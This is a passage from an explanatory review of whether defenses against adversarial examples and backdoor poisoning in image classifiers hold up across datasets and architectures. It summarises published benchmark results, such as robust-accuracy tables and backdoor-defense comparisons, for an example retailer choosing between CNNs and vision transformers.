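| Ensemble Diversity | trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | −11.2 | −0.7 | +1.5 / +1.3 |
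| k-Winners-Take-All | keeps only the largest activations in each layer | −12.4 | −4.8 | −5.3 / −0.5 |

Buffer Zones ranks first and k-Winners-Take-All last on both datasets, but the order between them changes. The Odds defense drops from second to fifth and Feature Distillation from fourth to eighth, while Error Correcting Codes rises from seventh to a tie for third. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.6, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

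Mahmood and colleagues regard a gain below 25 points as marginal. On each dataset, only two of the nine defenses gain at least 25 points, and only one defense does so on both. The Odds defense does so only on CIFAR-10, and the random transformations only on Fashion-MNIST. One of the two best defenses on either dataset therefore does much less on the other.

Some of these changes have identifiable causes. Feature Distillation compresses some image frequencies more than others, and its two compression settings have to suit the dataset. Mahmood and colleagues tried 100 combinations of these settings. On CIFAR-10, several gave a reasonable balance between clean accuracy and resistance to a simple attack, but none did on Fashion-MNIST, where the best resistance they found was 9%.

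The random transformations needed adjustment too. Two of the ten groups alter colors, so they can't be used on Fashion-MNIST's grayscale pictures of clothing. Clean accuracy fell to about 48% on CIFAR-10 with all ten groups, and to about 72% on Fashion-MNIST with the other eight. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that the developer has to choose the transformations for each dataset. Testing the ImageNet version unchanged on another dataset would test those choices as much as the idea behind the defense.

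The cause is less clear for the Odds defense. Its rejection thresholds are set using one set of adversarial examples, on the assumption that they will work for others. Also, when the detector rejects an image, the attacker gets no label for it and cannot use it to train the substitute network. This loss of training data may have widened the gap in results between the two datasets.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about the effect of the dataset. Most defenses used a ResNet on CIFAR-10 but VGG16, an older convolutional design, on Fashion-MNIST, so the network changed along with the dataset. Also, Mahmood had earlier invented the defense that ranked first on both datasets, and had designed it for this kind of attacker.

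A gain in this table also does not show that a defense is robust to an attacker with full access. Four of the nine defenses are among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke that year. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 50% to 0.16%, of Error Correcting Codes to 5%, and of the Odds defense to zero. The Odds defense therefore worked on CIFAR-10 only against an attacker who cannot see the parameters, and even that protection did not transfer to other datasets.

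### Nine schemes on three datasets

Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, compared nine training schemes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. One was their own invention, random spiking, which replaces the outputs of some units near the input with random noise during training. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack with full access to the network, so the results are again distances, and higher is better. The table has eight of the schemes:

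| Scheme | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | 1.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Distillation | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| MagNet | 2.22 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Dropout with adversarial examples | 2.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Random spiking | 2.06 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Random spiking with dropout | 1.79 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Random spiking with adversarial examples | 2.36 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

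Dropout with adversarial examples in the training data is the best scheme on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it is barely distinguishable from no defense. The adversarial examples come from Carlini and Wagner's attack, so this is not Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

Random spiking has the opposite pattern. On MNIST, it made the network slightly easier to fool, or clearly easier when combined with dropout, so an inventor who had tried it only there would probably have abandoned it. On the other two datasets, it roughly doubled or tripled the distance. Results on toy datasets can therefore understate a defense's usefulness as well as overstate it. However, none of these distances on CIFAR-10 is large enough for a person to notice.

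The ranking of the defenses also depends on the attack. When Ge and colleagues required each adversarial example to fool eight similarly trained networks at once, random spiking with adversarial examples ranked first on MNIST too, with a distance of 3.18 compared with 2.93 for dropout with adversarial examples.

The results on MNIST differ from those on the other datasets, but MNIST also had a different network. Ge and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and the same wide ResNet for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Comparing Fashion-MNIST with CIFAR-10 therefore comes closer to testing a change of data alone, although there were some differences in how the researchers varied the training images. Most schemes rank similarly on both. The exception is dropout with adversarial examples, which multiplied the distance by 2.75 on Fashion-MNIST but increased it by only 6% on CIFAR-10.

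## Experiments that change only the network

Many of these re-tests changed both the network and the dataset, but changing the network alone can be enough to make a defense fail. Carlini and Wagner found that using reduced MNIST digits helped a fully connected network but not a convolutional one. The retailer would go from a network with two convolutional layers to a ResNet or a ViT, so the change of network matters as much as the change from clothing thumbnails to photographs.

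### Why the network can matter

Some defenses rely on a part that only certain networks have. Feature denoising, for example, inserts blocks that smooth a network's feature maps, the grids of values that its convolutional layers produce. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had to use a ResNet-34 with the blocks built in to compare this defense with their own. A standard ViT produces a list of numbers for each image patch instead of such grids, so the blocks would need to be adapted for it.

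Defenses that rely on batch normalization have a similar problem. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. A defense that keeps separate averages for clean and attacked images has no batch averages to separate in a standard ViT, which normalizes each image on its own. Backdoor defenses that remove suspicious convolutional channels also need changes to work on a ViT.

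Other defenses run on any network but need different settings. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that the optimizer they used to train CNNs made ViTs less accurate, so they trained the ViTs with a different optimizer and learning schedule. The perturbation budget can also change by accident, because some ready-made networks take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. A change of 1 on that scale equals about 128 steps on the usual one, so copying the budget between networks with different scales would make the attack much stronger or weaker. Awad and colleagues avoided this by adding a conversion layer to every network that lacked one.

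Network size also affects how well a defense works, but larger networks don't always do better. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks could not learn from attacked images at all. Ding and colleagues' widest ResNet fit its training images better than narrower ResNets did, but it did slightly worse on new images.

### One training method on 36 networks

Awad and colleagues trained 29 CNNs and seven ViTs on ImageNet-1K with free adversarial training, a cheaper form of the standard method. Instead of running a complete attack before each update, the free version goes through each batch several times in a row (here, four) and uses every gradient computation twice, once to adjust the attack and once to update the network. The training budget was 2/255. Awad and colleagues then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD on 50,000 validation images. The table has 11 of the 36 networks:

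| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3Small | 2.6 | 56.6% | 27.4% | 9.3% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 5.3 | 64.7% | 34.8% | 13.6% |
| EfficientNetB7 | 66.7 | 68.6% | 40.8% | 18.5% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 60.6% | 31.5% | 13.2% |
| ResNet152 | 60.4 | 62.2% | 33.0% | 14.1% |
| ResNetRS50 | 35.7 | 67.4% | 38.7% | 18.2% |
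| ViT-Tiny/32 | 6.1 | 50.1% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
| ViT-Small/16 | 22.1 | 67.8% | 36.0% | 13.2% |
| ViT-Base/32 | 88.2 | 59.3% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 86.6 | 68.3% | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 304.3 | 72.4% | 36.6% | 12.6% |

The method gave all 36 networks some robustness, but their robust accuracy ranged from 20.2% to 40.8% at a budget of 2/255 and from 5.5% to 19.0% at 4/255. The highest accuracy was about twice the lowest at the smaller budget and more than three times the lowest at the larger one. Differences in clean accuracy explain only part of this variation. Of the images each network classified correctly without an attack, it still got between 40% (ViT-Tiny/32) and 60% (NASNetLarge, a large CNN) right at 2/255.

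The number of parameters does not predict these results well. EfficientNetB0 was more robust than ResNet152 at 2/255 with less than a tenth of the parameters. ResNet152 has more than twice the parameters of ResNet50 but gained only 1.5 points over it, while ResNetRS50, a revised design, gained 7.2 points with 40% more parameters. Among the ViTs, patch size had a large effect. ViT-Base/16 cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and ViT-Base/32 into patches of 32 by 32. They have nearly the same number of parameters, but their robust accuracies differ by 9 points.

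Whether a ViT is more robust than a CNN can depend on the size of the attack. ViT-Large/16 beat ResNet50 by 5 points at 2/255, the budget used in training, but was slightly behind at 4/255. Comparing the two families isolates the effect of the network less well than comparing models within a family, because the ViTs were trained with a different optimizer, different image cropping and a fixed 300 passes through the data. PGD was the strongest attack in these tests, and AutoAttack would probably lower all the figures.

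### What a place on RobustBench measures

The RobustBench leaderboard allows a wider comparison because it covers many training methods as well as many networks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues fix the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet-1K, and run AutoAttack on the submitted networks. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one looks for the smallest change that leads to a wrong class, and one uses only the network's outputs.

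Croce and colleagues exclude defenses that give attackers no useful gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization loop for every input. Such features often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of the remaining defenses. One of these networks had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack, but 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran the last of its four attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one.

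The same problem may affect the current leaders. The top entries in Bunzel's 2026 summary have robust accuracies of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet-1K. Both appear to use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's features and can be added after training. As of about 2025, Croce and colleagues' RobustBench collection of downloadable networks listed MeanSparse networks with the same clean accuracies but robust accuracies of only 73.1% and 58.9%. The lower figures probably come from stronger attacks, since RobustBench aims to record the best known attack result for each network.

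By these lower figures, Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 leads on CIFAR-10 with 73.7%. Swin-L, a large vision transformer that relates image patches to one another within small windows, leads on ImageNet-1K with 59.7%.

The collection has five pairs of entries under the L-infinity norm that seem to be the same network with and without MeanSparse, a defense that had appeared to work on any network. In each pair, the network without MeanSparse is more robust, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. An apparent gain on several architectures can therefore come from an attack that has the same weakness on all of them.

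A network's rank also mixes the effects of its training method, architecture and training data. The collection makes it possible to separate them to some extent, because some groups entered several networks trained with one method. Examples are Singh and colleagues (2023) and Salman and colleagues (2020) on ImageNet-1K, and Gowal and colleagues (2021) on CIFAR-10. Other networks appear several times with different methods:

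| Dataset | What stays the same | What varies | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Singh and colleagues' method | six networks, small to large | 48.1–57.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | Salman and colleagues' method | three ResNets | 25.3–38.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | Swin-B network | four methods | 38.3–56.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 network | three methods | 26.2–35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal and colleagues' method | three ResNets | 58.5–66.1% |
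| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 network | 15 methods | 54.9–67.7% |

In these examples, changing the network moves robust accuracy by 8 to 13 points, and changing the method moves it by 9 to 18. The method therefore seems to matter somewhat more, but the comparison is rough because a "method" on the leaderboard can include a different starting network, longer training or more data, and some rows cover many more entries than others.

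Extra data alone can raise robust accuracy as much as a better method can. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues entered a large network, WideResNet-70-16, trained with and without additional images. Its robust accuracy was 65.9% with them and 57.1% without. A year later, they trained a much smaller 18-layer ResNet with generated images and reached 58.5%, slightly more than the large network without extra data. Croce and colleagues mark entries that use extra data and let visitors search by architecture, so readers can look for fairer comparisons than the overall ranking provides.

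In Singh and colleagues' entries, ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN, reached 56.1% with their method, and ViT-B reached 54.7%. They gave both a convolutional first stage, so this ViT is partly a CNN. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reported a slightly higher result for the transformer, with 56.2% for Swin-B and 55.8% for ConvNeXt-B. With a good training method, a CNN and a transformer of similar size differed by 1.5 points or less. The retailer can therefore choose a ViT without giving up much robustness, provided that someone has already worked out how to train it.

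The retailer most needs to know whether the better of two methods on one network is also better on another. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues' 2021 method was 1.8 to 2.7 points ahead of one by Rebuffi and colleagues on all three ResNets that both groups entered. Smaller differences are less reliable. Rebuffi and colleagues' method was 0.9 points ahead of one by Pang and colleagues on WideResNet-70-16, but 0.3 points behind on the smaller WideResNet-28-10.

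### An input cleaner for unfamiliar networks

A defense that works on the image before it reaches the classifier should be easier to move to another network. Liu and colleagues designed theirs, called MAPE, for this purpose. A separate network $E$ estimates the attacker's change to an image $x$, and the classifier receives

$$\hat{x} = x - E(x)$$

Liu and colleagues trained this cleaner with classifiers from ten CNN families and kept the classifiers' parameters fixed. For each batch of images, an algorithm picks one classifier as the source of the attacks. It favors classifiers that it has used less often and whose outputs differ from those of the previous classifier.

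This variety made accuracy depend less on which network the attacks came from. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a cleaner with only one classifier, ResNet-34, and tested it on Mini-ImageNet, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, at 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy was 7.2 points lower when the attacks came from a ShuffleNet (a small CNN) than when they came from ResNet-34. With MAPE, the difference was only 1.7 points.

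They then placed the trained cleaner in front of VGG-19 and ViT-S/16, neither of which had taken part in its training. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and came from two other unfamiliar CNNs. The results on Mini-ImageNet, with ranges covering five attack methods and both sources, were:

| Classifier | Clean, no defense | Attacked, no defense | Clean, with MAPE | Attacked, with MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
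| VGG-19 | 70.3% | 3.7–29.4% | 69.3% | 64.6–68.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 90.5% | 50.9–76.3% | 89.4% | 85.5–88.1% |

The component works on a ViT even though every classifier used in training was a CNN. This is strong evidence that the component itself can be moved to another network without retraining, at least against attacks of this kind.

The cleaner, MAPE, was weaker against attacks from a ViT. When Liu and colleagues used ViT-S/16 to attack ResNet-34 on Mini-ImageNet, accuracy with MAPE was 64% to 66%, compared with 69% to 75% for attacks from CNNs. The ViT's attacks did less damage than the CNNs' attacks to the undefended ResNet-34, so MAPE must have been worse at removing them. Liu and colleagues did not test MAPE with a ViT as both the source and the target of the attack, the case that would matter most to a retailer using a ViT.

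None of these attackers knew anything about the cleaner. Liu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the parameters of both the cleaner and ResNet-34. Two iterative attacks of this kind reduced MAPE's accuracy to about 0.1%, compared with about 16% for an adversarially trained ResNet-34. An attacker who knew only the design and the training data, and trained a copy of both networks, reduced MAPE's accuracy to between 51% and 64%. MAPE therefore protects several networks as long as its parameters stay secret, but gives almost no protection on any dataset or network where an attacker can obtain them.

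### Protecting images from unknown networks

Someone who publishes photographs can also use small perturbations to try to stop others from training on the images without permission. The perturbations are meant to make the images "unlearnable", so that a network trained on them does badly on ordinary images. The person training the network chooses its architecture, so the publisher has to prepare for architectures that may not exist yet.

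The basic method uses a stand-in network with parameters $\theta$ and looks for changes $\delta$ that solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $L$ is the average loss over the images. An attacker normally makes the loss larger, but here the changes make it smaller. They give the network an easy clue to each label, so it learns the clue instead of what the picture shows. The clue is absent from ordinary images, and the network then fails on them.

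Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested eight such methods, including their own, called SSC. They made the changes with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, and trained four kinds of CNN on the changed images. All four started from parameters learned on ImageNet, and their early layers stayed fixed during training. The table gives the accuracy of the unauthorized networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for five of the methods, so lower is better for the publisher:

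| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMN (the basic method) | 65.2% | 60.5% | 52.3% | 68.8% |
| NTGA | 66.8% | 62.9% | 37.0% | 64.4% |
| AR | 64.1% | 73.6% | 53.2% | 80.7% |
| SHR | 46.9% | 41.0% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| SSC | 33.0% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 42.2% |

SSC gave the best protection on all four networks, and also on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The ranking of the other methods varied by network. NTGA was the worst of the five on ResNet-18 but second best on DenseNet-121, with a 30-point difference between the two results. Three of the five methods (EMN, NTGA and SHR) did better on ResNet-50 than on the ResNet-18 used to produce the changes, so protection was not always weaker on unfamiliar networks. All four networks are CNNs, so these results don't show how well SSC works against a ViT.

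The starting parameters mattered even more than the architecture. When a ResNet-18 started from random parameters, EMN held its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 18.5% and SSC held it to 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Starting from parameters trained on ImageNet raised its accuracy to 65.2% under EMN and 33.0% under SSC. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute the increase to the fixed early layers, which had learned to respond to broad shapes in natural images and filtered out much of the finer pattern that the protection relies on.

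A publisher could tailor the changes to one set of starting parameters. Wang, Ni and colleagues did this for a widely used set from ImageNet. The unauthorized network reached only 28% accuracy when it started from that set, but 45% or higher when the same architecture started from other parameters. A test on the same architecture can therefore overestimate protection if it also uses the same starting parameters.

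The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by training a network's early layers to respond even more strongly to a picture's content. This raised accuracy on SSC-protected CIFAR-10 images to between 45% and 55%, depending on the strength of the training. They do not report testing SSC against JPEG compression, adversarial training or programs that clean images, although they describe all three as known ways to weaken such protection.

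### How one defended network can expose another

A defense on one network can also affect the security of others, because attackers may use the defended network for practice. Awad and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes a network more useful for this. They made attacks on four small architectures, each in a defended and an undefended version, and used them against eight larger architectures, again in both versions. The attack was designed to transfer between architectures and had a budget of 16/255. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets, so lower figures mean better attacks:

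| Network used to make the attack | Defended targets | Undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Undefended | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks made on defended networks did more damage to both kinds of target, and this held between CNNs and ViTs as well as within each family. To explain this, Awad and colleagues examined which parts of an image influence each network. For a picture of an ostrich, an undefended DenseNet relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the defended version relied on the head, body and legs. Other networks are more likely to use these larger features too, so an attack that disrupts the features works on more of them.

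The size of the effect depends heavily on how large a change the attacker may make to an image. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of only 2/255, an eighth of the 16/255 allowed here. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that tests at 16/255 overstate transfer, because such large changes can make many networks get an image wrong whether or not they share a weakness.

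They used a budget of 4/255 and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. An attack made on one of them fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 14% to 42% for attacks made directly on the target. Attacks from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled the defended ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, so the effect still existed, but at this budget it is a much smaller problem than Awad and colleagues' figures suggest.

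The effect was larger for systems that answer questions about images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the language model fixed and switched between three adversarially trained versions of the image encoder, including FARE and SimCLIP. Attacks made with FARE succeeded against SimCLIP 11.6% of the time, almost as often as attacks made directly on SimCLIP (12.8%). All three versions have the same architecture, which may have made transfer easier.

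Defenses that clean the image had a much more serious shared weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight of these "purifiers", from simple blurring and JPEG compression to diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it. Behind each was the same undefended ResNet-50. An ordinary PGD attack that ignored the purifier succeeded 16% of the time on average. They then attacked the ResNet-50 through a simplified diffusion purifier, averaging gradients over its random choices, and used the resulting images against all eight. The average success rate rose to 79%, although the attack had used none of the eight purifiers. (About 7 points of this may be errors that purification causes even without an attack.)

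Images made with a simple averaging filter as the practice purifier fooled DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for images made with the simplified diffusion purifier. The attacker knew the classifier, so the experiment does not show what happens when the attacker knows neither the classifier nor the purifier. But if the retailer used a public classifier, keeping the purifier secret would probably add little protection.

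## Surveys and large comparisons across datasets, networks and attacks

Experiments that change only the data or only the network help explain why a defense fails, but each covers only a few defenses. Several groups have tested many published defenses on many combinations of dataset, network and attack, which gives a better idea of how common such failures are. The largest of these comparisons concern backdoors, which the retailer also has reason to worry about, because customers' photographs may end up in the training data and an attacker can upload pictures too.

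### What researchers usually test

*SoK*, which Gorka Abad and colleagues published in November 2025, starts with a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. All but two come from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security.

Most of the papers used three datasets, one to three types of network, and one to five attacks. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% of the papers included ImageNet-1K. Some of the defenses are for text or other data, so the share is probably a little higher among defenses for images. ResNets were the most common networks. The most common attacks were BadNets, which adds a small patch to an image, and Blended, which overlays a faint second picture. Both date from 2017, and none of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021.

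Abad and colleagues describe the 73% in two ways. In their introduction, it is the share of defenses tested on at least one of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, they write that these defenses "evaluate only on MNIST or CIFAR-10", which would be much worse. Their count of datasets supports the introduction, because "most" papers used three. If 73% had used only MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both, then either one dataset or two would be the number used in at least 36.5% of the papers. At most 27% could have used three, so three would not be the most common number. By the same arithmetic, at most two thirds of the papers can have used only these two datasets, and fewer than half if "most" means a majority.

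About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). These figures may overstate how many papers test their defenses well, since most of the defenses that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke in 2020 had already been tested against an adaptive attacker.

Many papers also leave out results that a user would need. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers report the attack success rate and 48% report the clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares are about 80% and 39%. Without the clean accuracy, a reader can't tell whether a low attack success rate means that the defense removed the backdoor or that it wrecked the network. Only about 5% of all the papers report how long the defense takes to run.

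### Three ways to fail on a larger dataset

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with 16 published defenses. They used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), three CNNs (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They tampered with 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training images (the poisoning rate), and also ran the defenses on untouched data. Besides BadNets and Blended, they tested WaNet, which warps the image slightly, AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, and Narcissus, which leaves the labels of the tampered images correct.

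AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K even without a defense, with attack success rates below 6%, so only the other three attacks can be compared across all three datasets. The CIFAR-100 averages also include AdvDoor and, at poisoning rates of up to 1%, Narcissus. Narcissus cannot exceed that rate because it tampers only with images of one class, and each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100.

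The results for five of the defenses differ widely. PDB plants the defender's own backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's. NAD retrains the network on clean images, with a second network as its teacher. Trap and Replace steers the backdoor into a small part of the network and then replaces that part. I-BAU searches for a single change that misleads the network on many images, then trains the network to resist it. Metasift selects a clean subset of the training images before training begins.

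On MNIST, both PDB and NAD kept clean accuracy between about 92% and 99% and ASR between roughly 10% and 18%. The table averages results over networks and attacks for the other two datasets at a poisoning rate of 5%. The row without a defense is only a rough guide because it averages over all poisoning rates and, on CIFAR-100, includes Narcissus.

| Defense | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K | ASR, ImageNet-1K |
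|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 74% | 71% | 74% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | did not finish | did not finish |
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

PDB produced no result on ImageNet-1K because it did not finish within ten hours. AIBD and Compatibility Clustering also ran out of time, and some runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Such defenses might work on a large dataset, but few people have the computing resources to test them.

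I-BAU finished running and left an ASR of 4.4%, but the resulting network classified fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures correctly. The low ASR is misleading by itself, because a network this damaged rarely gives the attacker's intended answer when its answers have little to do with the input. Trap and Replace did less damage, but the network still lost about four fifths of its accuracy.

NAD's accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 0.1%, which is what a network would score by giving the same answer for every picture, since there are 1,000 classes. If that answer is the attacker's target, every image with a trigger counts as a successful attack, and otherwise none does. The averages fit this explanation. NAD's attack success rate (ASR) averaged 50.0% at most poisoning rates and 42.9%, or three sevenths, at another, as if every run had scored either 0% or 100%. It was also 50.0% when there was no backdoor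 at all. The ASR therefore probably doesn't show whether NAD removes backdoors from large networks.

Other defenses preserved the network's accuracy but left the backdoor working. BadExpert, which tries to detect incoming images that contain a trigger, kept accuracy on clean images at 76.9% on ImageNet-1K at the same poisoning rate, but 69.0% of the attacks still succeeded.

For the retailer, this last kind of failure is the most dangerous. The retailer would easily notice a run that never ends or a network that can't tell a shoe from a handbag. But measuring ASR requires images that contain the attacker's trigger. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) points out that defenders don't have such images, so they can't tell whether the backdoor is still there.

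Metasift was the only defense in the comparison that worked on ImageNet-1K, but it did much worse on the smaller CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, it kept ASR at or below 1.4% at every poisoning rate and barely reduced the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it left the network with an accuracy of about 12%, and ASR rose from 8.3% at the lowest poisoning rate to 68.3% at the highest. A developer who had tested it only on CIFAR-100 would have rejected it. One possible reason for the difference is that CIFAR-100 has so few training images per class that a clean subset may be too small to train on.

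### Do other comparisons find the same decline?

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 11,492 tests of a defense against an attack, using 12 attacks, 16 defenses, five poisoning rates and four networks, including ViT-B/16. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. On a ResNet at a poisoning rate of 5%, most defenses did about as well on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB as on CIFAR-10, but much worse on Tiny ImageNet.

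They also checked whether a network gives the correct answer again once a defense has disabled the trigger, rather than some third answer that would defeat the attacker but not help the user. Defenses restored the correct answer best on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200), so recovery got worse as the number of classes grew. Clean accuracy doesn't follow the same order, since the same ResNet without a backdoor reaches 98.1% on GTSRB's traffic signs and only 93.7% on CIFAR-10. As with adversarial examples, a dataset that is easier to classify can be harder to defend.

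Dunnett and colleagues ran even more experiments, 122,236 of them. They tested 16 defenses against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, using four CNNs. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten random selections of those images. Most of the best defenses were again worse at restoring the correct answer on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, and worse still on Tiny ImageNet. The attack success rate against four of them also rose on the harder datasets.

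The comparison used two simple methods from 2018 as baselines. Fine-pruning removes units that seem to serve the backdoor, and plain fine-tuning continues training on clean images. None of the newer pruning methods improved on fine-pruning's typical results. Of the newer fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat plain fine-tuning at removing the backdoor and restoring correct answers, and both reduced accuracy on clean images more than plain fine-tuning did. The newer methods had presumably shown larger gains in the settings their inventors chose. For example, AWN and RNP were designed later to improve on a pruning method called ANP, but ANP did consistently better than both in this comparison.

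Dunnett and colleagues used a modified version of the software that Wu and colleagues wrote, so their agreement is not fully independent, and an error in the shared code could affect both. Abad and colleagues worked from the inventors' own code and, apart from CIFAR-100, used different datasets, so their results are a better check on the general pattern.

I-BAU's results differed widely across the three comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that it did relatively well at all five poisoning rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, except against a few attacks. Dunnett and colleagues tested a wider range of settings and found it worse than plain fine-tuning at removing the backdoor, restoring correct answers and preserving accuracy. It ruined the network on ImageNet-1K.

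### Networks, triggers and poisoning rates

Abad and colleagues also found large differences between networks on the same dataset. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace worked well with DenseNet-121, where about 7% of attacks still succeeded and clean accuracy was about 63%. With ViT-B/16, about 51% of attacks still succeeded. Even on MNIST, many defenses substantially reduced the transformer's accuracy, though most left the CNNs' accuracy high.

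For many defenses, the transformer was the hardest network to protect on CIFAR-100, but with Metasift on ImageNet-1K it kept the highest clean accuracy of the four networks, and almost no attacks on it succeeded. The effect of changing the network therefore depends on the dataset and the defense. A retailer who knew how a defense performs with a ViT on small images and with a CNN on photographs couldn't add the two effects together to predict how it would perform with a ViT on photographs.

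Three pruning methods (ANP, BNP and EP) rely on batch normalization, as Wu and colleagues note, so they need changes before they can run on a standard ViT. Even among CNNs, attacks in Dunnett and colleagues' tests succeeded noticeably more often against ANP on MobileNet than on the other networks.

SAU was the most consistent defense across the four networks Dunnett and colleagues tested, and its results varied only slightly between them. But the attack success rate against SAU rose on the datasets with more classes, so testing a defense on several networks doesn't replace testing it on several datasets. The researchers found that results often differed more between datasets than between networks. However, all four networks were CNNs, and including a transformer might have widened the differences between networks.

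A defense's results also depend on the trigger. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD reduced ASR to 1% or less against simple local triggers while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was much harder to stop. AIBD and Metasift blocked it only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits, and Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 22% with a clean accuracy of about 53%. A defense that stops a difficult attack can still fail against an easy one. With Compatibility Clustering, BadNets still had an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, although it is the oldest and most familiar attack in the set.

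Detectors that examine a finished network also work better in some settings than in others. Abad and colleagues planted backdoors in ten networks and tested three such detectors on them. The detectors caught many of the successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors, but Narcissus evaded them. On average, they worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. One detector, Unicorn, couldn't process MNIST's grayscale images without changes to its code.

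Even the poisoning rate can determine whether a defense works. ABL is based on the assumption that a network learns tampered images faster than ordinary ones, so it sets aside the 500 images the network learns fastest and later makes the network forget them. Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attack that leaves labels correct. All 500 images had been tampered with when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none had when it was 5%. At the lower rate, ABL would therefore have made the network forget 500 untampered images and keep the backdoor.

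Dunnett and colleagues, by contrast, found that the poisoning rate made little difference to most defenses. The two studies may disagree partly because the lowest rate Dunnett and colleagues tested was 1%, while Wu and colleagues started at 0.1%. Dunnett and colleagues also left out ABL because they considered only methods that repair a network that has already been trained.

### What a single score can hide

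With so many combinations, it is tempting to reduce each defense to one number. Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) to measure how consistent a defense is across datasets. For a defense $d$, they take an experiment $e$ (the same settings on every dataset), average its ASR over the datasets to get $\mu_{d,e}$, and measure how far each dataset's ASR lies from that average:

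$$\mathrm{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\mathrm{ASR}^{D_i}_{d,e}-\mu_{d,e}\right|$$

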